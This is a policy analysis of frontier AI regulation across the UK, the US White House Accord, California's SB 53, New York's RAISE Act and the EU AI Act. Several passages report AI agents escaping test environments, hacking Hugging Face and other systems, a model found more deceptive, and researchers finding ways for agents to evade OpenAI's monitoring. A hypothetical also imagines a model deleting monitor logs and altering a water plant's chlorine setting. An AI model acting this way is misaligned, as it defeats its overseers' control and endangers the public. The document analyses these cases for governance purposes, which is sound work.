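The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the legislation, and a parliamentary committee called for it in September 2026. That month the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

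On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, and read from a letter the institute had just sent him. The institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appeared to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It could not say whether AI might eventually build better AI without human involvement. It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Much of this concerns what happens inside companies before a release, where the institute depends most on their goodwill.

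Burnham responded with a principle for all countries, that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

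That order is defensible because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British statute cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas. But Parliament could set conditions for selling models in Britain, as the EU does for its own market, and give the institute a legal right to test them. Unlike the compact, neither step needs the consent of the G20, which works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. To secure the compact, Burnham would have to persuade the Trump administration, which prefers companies to police themselves.

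### American promises before the Accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They agreed, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models' files from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish a report on each significant new model. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Common Dreams reported that civil society groups welcomed the commitments as "only a first step" and asked for enforceable rules.

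In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to require developers to report the training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. An existing statute could therefore support a compulsory rule for frontier models without new legislation from Congress. But a later president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

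Trump's own June 2026 order on frontier models was milder. It asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Giving access is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

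### The Accord on Super Intelligence

A series of incidents then put more pressure on the companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar episodes. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The White House has since listed xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

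The companies promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the document:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
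2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Banks have a similar arrangement, which can work when the auditors know what standard to apply, but the Accord does not supply one. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For instance, a company could ask its auditor to check whether a monitoring system runs every night, but not whether the system would notice a model that was hiding something. The four layers also do not include publishing the auditor's findings. A board committee, in turn, has no more power than the board itself. Mark Zuckerberg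 controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors whose reports he disliked.

The signatories had no dates to meet until 3 December, when they met the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now agreed to do:

| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
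| Engage an auditor from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on New Year's Eve has met its deadline even if the auditor does not start until summer. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker still, because the White House says only that each company "will aim" to hold it (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

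Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six. The six also include no Chinese developer, although American companies can download and use Chinese models.

### What follows if a company fails to comply

The Accord creates no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility.

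The task force has used firmer language. It took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, an incident a State Department spokesman described to Gold (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Its leaders then warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but did not tell them what the consequence would be. The task force is building a system for developers to report breaches and similar problems. It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

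An older law may give these promises some force. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The FTC can treat a company's false public statement as a deceptive practice. It has used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies or falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. It could easily act against a developer that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but would struggle to show that a developer's controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined the word. Because the offence is deception, the FTC could probably do little about a company that openly withdrew from the Accord.

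### How companies kept their earlier promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' files from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 scores of zero.

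Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a zero does not prove that a company left its files unprotected. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The zeros do show that outsiders could not tell whether the files were protected. A high score does not guarantee safe conduct either. OpenAI had the best score, but according to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

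Some developers have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its first report on the model until 16 April. Google called the early version experimental, though anyone could use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a report and took about six weeks to publish one. A developer that decides which models its commitments cover can also leave a model out without breaking them. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

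These were delays of weeks in publishing documents, and no one has shown that they led to harm. But a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on a model, and publishing one is a small burden compared with postponing a release.

### When companies hold a model back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No American law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and no regulator could have tested it and reached a decision as quickly.

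On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to increase capabilities.

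Both cases are good evidence that companies sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is less clear how much safer this makes the public. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a little longer than planned. Outsiders know about these decisions mainly because the companies or the press disclosed them, and they cannot tell how often a company saw similar results and released the model anyway.

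Competition makes such restraint expensive. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work would save a developer $500 million in lawsuits and lost trust. If it waits alone, customers move to a rival and it loses $1 billion in sales, which leaves it $500 million worse off. If all its rivals wait too, it loses only $200 million in sales and comes out $300 million ahead. Yet it might gain more by releasing its model while the others wait, so each company has a reason to doubt the others' promises.

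Companies have written this concern into their own rules. Since April 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training when it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as it did in November, but nobody can require it to.

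The Accord's shared deadlines reduce the problem slightly, because six competitors must hire auditors at the same time. But the Accord does not require them to delay a model when an auditor finds something wrong, and a delay is where competition would hurt them most. The process has at least been quick. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, whereas the FTC needed more than two years to make its impersonation rule. The signatories can also revise their standards as testing improves, without asking Congress to amend a statute.

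A binding system could keep some of this flexibility. At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, AI executives proposed that governments and companies share some oversight through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer only if public officials and civil society help write the standards and companies have to follow them. Engineers could then update the technical details every few months. Companies that waited for an auditor's approval would lose fewer customers to rivals that did not wait, because those rivals would be breaking the rules.

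## California's disclosure law for frontier developers

California has twice tried to turn frontier developers' promises into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), developers would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, build a "shutdown capability", and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophes such as a chemical attack. They would also have needed an outside audit every year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

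The duty of care was the most contentious part. Under it, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had followed its own protocol perfectly.

Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also didn't consider whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening on the state bill.

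### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies ways to check it.

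Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, was already sponsoring a smaller bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The new law dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits, but it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Newsom's complaint about small, dangerous models applies to it equally. The main change was that a company wrongly covered by the threshold now has to complete some paperwork rather than face a lawsuit over its safety decisions.

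### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount, so it would not have made Meta a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

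| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
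| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

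A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics and then keep to it. The topics include how it sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased models and uses outside evaluators. But the statute does not say where the thresholds should be, or require a developer to use outside evaluators.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now risk a penalty if the model was above the compute threshold. Google might still have a defence, because it had called that version experimental and the law does not count access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model as a release.

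Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Engineers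 outside the safety team have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue has duties under the law but cannot be fined for ignoring them.

### One incident on the reporting clock

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to run experiments. On 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has been deleting entries from the logs its monitors read and using the gaps to search the internet for industrial control systems.

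The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". When a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's staff conclude that the incident meets both conditions. They have until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, a short description, their reasons for thinking it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

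At two o'clock on Wednesday the staff find that the model has reached the controls of a water treatment plant and changed the chlorine setting. People could now die, so the company has until two o'clock on Thursday to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. It can amend its first report later.

The Office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public may not see it, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests. The incident would probably appear in anonymous form in the Office's annual report the following January. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

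If the same model had instead stolen $900 million from a bank without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the company would probably not have had to report it. The loss would fall below the $1 billion threshold, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have less to report.

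### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The imaginary company would therefore have to notify New York by Thursday 4 March, twelve days before its Californian deadline. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

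New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, contrasted it with California's law, which had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought New York's text much closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed a law built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

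### How much companies disclosed before the law

The best measurements of what developers disclose date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

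The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed many indicators and added companies, so part of the fall comes from changes to the test. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

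SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers must comply, even though it was one of the topics companies were most secretive about. The law does not require developers to publish the figure, so outsiders still have to estimate it, as they do for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' versions of the documents that SB 53 has since made compulsory. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

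| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice among peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Their findings on wording matter more for SB 53. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The attorney general can penalise a company that breaks its framework, but commitments worded this way are hard to break.

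### What happens inside the company

Developers increasingly use their best models for their own research, sometimes long before release. SB 53 requires a summary of the risks from this internal use but does not specify what goes in it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions include how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors.

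The paper is a proposal and does not measure how many companies could answer. Under the proposal, companies could publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, since a rival could learn from an exact account of how a company uses its computing power. Companies would also report test scores at least every 90 days, which fits California's quarterly schedule.

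A review of OpenAI found the kind of detail that a summary can leave out. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used, as of 21 July, to monitor its internal AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

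A company can truthfully write that it monitors its agents without disclosing which agents it leaves out or how easily the others could evade monitoring. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The review apparently led to this improvement, but OpenAI had chosen to give the researchers access, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to send inspectors.

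### Complaints and enforcement

The first public complaint came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive test for that ability.

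OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group the California Legislature lists as a sponsor of the bill, read the same documents and disagreed. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has been made public.

A much bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it.

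Yet Pho reported that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers involve injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if there is proof that this materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would probably have covered the attack. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model did something unprompted that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm occurred. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

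Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

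The complaint's title page lists the state's unfair competition statute and an 1872 nuisance provision, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a breach of another law can support an unfair competition claim. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

Alabama, which has no comparable frontier law, used its consumer protection statute to demand similar information. Two of the sixteen requests in its subpoena cover other intrusions and uses of credentials by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Supporters of existing law can reasonably point out that old statutes have done more against OpenAI than the new one, but both states acted only after the attack became public. If Bonta is right about the other 80 incidents, a reporting duty with a lower threshold would have revealed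 many of them without a subpoena.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the law should target companies, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a company behaves: how it protects its models from theft, what it lets them do internally, and whether managers listen to warnings. A rule based on one model's training compute accounts poorly for this behavior.

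A company could spend $2 billion a year and train five models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which together run its research. It would have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but SB 53 would not apply because no single model passes California's threshold. A rule based on spending would cover the company from the start. The company would also know in advance that it was covered, whereas a developer may not know how much compute a model will need until late in training.

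The Hugging Face attack supports this argument because the models were experimental and the alleged failures were in the company's test environment and monitoring. A review of a finished model before release would have come too late.

On the other hand, a spending rule would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or adapts someone else's, and it could burden a large company whose models are harmless. A company could also disguise its spending fairly easily, because it must decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. SB 53 mixes the two approaches. A developer comes under the law because of the compute used for its model, but its revenue determines how many duties it has, and most of the heavier duties concern the whole company. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change these definitions.

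### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the case for starting with transparency, which can build the evidence for later rules without halting AI development. Having to publish safety tests may also lead a company to run better ones, because customers, journalists and its own employees will read the results.

The transparency index suggests that this pressure is real but limited. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. SB 53 raises the minimum by requiring companies to publish something, but it adds no reward for publishing more.

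The law may discourage precise promises, because a developer that commits to a specific safeguard can now be fined for omitting it, while one that promises only to take appropriate measures probably cannot. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, which at least informs the public. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training.

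The fines are unlikely to affect a company's decision much. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 can fine, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Several violations would cost more, but the law does not specify how to count them. If someone discovers the breach, bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit could hurt the company more than the state's penalty.

Verification is the law's weakest point. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this objection. A watchdog group disputed OpenAI's framework after reading its documents closely, but the major discoveries about its internal systems came from the company it had attacked, two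 invited researchers and a subpoena.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Around the start of December, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator went further and proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Such limits would restrict what developers may do, regardless of how much they disclose.

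## The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, though it does not limit the pace of development. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers.

### Why the AI Act gained a chapter on models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. Each provider had to state its system's purpose, which determined the rules that applied. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same model could screen applicants, tutor children and write code, and OpenAI had not chosen any of these purposes. Legislators responded by adding separate rules for models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI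 Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts.

Without those rules, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would have been responsible for the tool, while OpenAI might have had no duties, even though only OpenAI could retrain the model or inspect its training data. Regulation by use also starts too late for some risks, because a thief can copy a model, or a model can escape from a test, before anyone has chosen a use for it. It still suits harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair rejections of job applicants. But legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, until at least December 2027, according to the European Commission, so the rules for general-purpose models, which were added later, took effect first.

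The Act therefore has to separate a model from the system built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found the boundary ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and everything else belongs to the system. Under that definition, a separate filter for dangerous requests would be part of the system, even though the model's developer may rely on the filter to meet its duties for the model.

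### Two tiers of duties

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but must still meet the other two.

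If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has four further duties, and open-source developers get no exemption:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and attack

The European Commission lists the risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

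### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The upper tier is meant for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due before training has finished.

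A developer can try to rebut the presumption. For example, if it used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, it can send the Commission test results showing that the model lags far behind the leading models. The Act treats such cases as exceptions, and the duties apply if the Commission is not persuaded.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach, and presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A company can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. This power is useful for a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which a rough estimate puts 3% below the threshold, because the Commission could examine what the model can do without settling whether it crosses the threshold.

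A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can prompt a designation. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, Stieffatre reports in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

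### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

A fixed threshold ages quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held for three years, there would be 4.5 halvings, and a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need:

10²⁵ / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold, for the same abilities. The Institute for Law & AI expects the same problem with California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it thinks models trained with less compute will soon surpass today's best. It also points out that there is no public data showing whether the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was above California's threshold.

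Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Under the Act's recitals, the compute used to generate those answers counts toward the small model's total. Suppose the large model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If training the small model takes another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold. Unless regulators also count the compute used to train the large model, the presumption does not apply to the small one, even though it has gained much of the large model's skill. The presumption also excludes the compute a model uses after release, which can make up for less training.

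The threshold will also capture more models that are nowhere near the frontier, because cheaper chips will let more developers pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising it would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient, capable ones, so no single number can fix both errors. Rebuttal and designation can fix them, provided the Commission knows what each model can do. At present it relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' declarations of compute and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

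### One model's path through the code of practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. This code is separate from the one on labelling synthetic media. Its safety chapter sets out a sequence of steps. A hypothetical model that is good at finding software flaws helps to illustrate them.

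The developer begins by identifying risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks its particular model might pose.

Next, the developer decides how much risk it will accept and writes this into its safety framework. These risk levels must be measurable where possible. Our developer will accept a model that can break into fewer than 20% of a set of simulated company networks. The code does not set this figure, but the developer must justify it and leave a safety margin.

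The developer then evaluates the model in a way that draws out its full abilities, so that a refusal is not mistaken for inability. The model breaks into 6 of 40 networks, or 15%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, which is above the acceptable limit. If 400 tests gave the same 15%, the upper bound would fall to about 19%, just within the limit. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

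If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it. It could train the model to refuse hacking requests, monitor accounts for signs of hacking, or limit access to vetted security firms. It must also protect the model's files, because anyone who stole them could run the model without these safeguards. The developer then reassesses the risk and must not release the model if the risk is still unacceptable.

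The developer sends the AI Office a report by the day of release, with the results and its reasons for proceeding. The developer can send it up to 15 working days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The Office does not have to approve the report, and the public may see only a summary. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, gives outside researchers access to test it, and updates the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

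A lax threshold is lawful in California as long as the developer keeps to it. The EU code, however, requires the developer to show that its threshold keeps risks acceptable, so the AI Office can dispute the 20% threshold itself.

### Who signed, and what refusal changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A year later the European Commission wrote that "most of the relevant providers" had signed.

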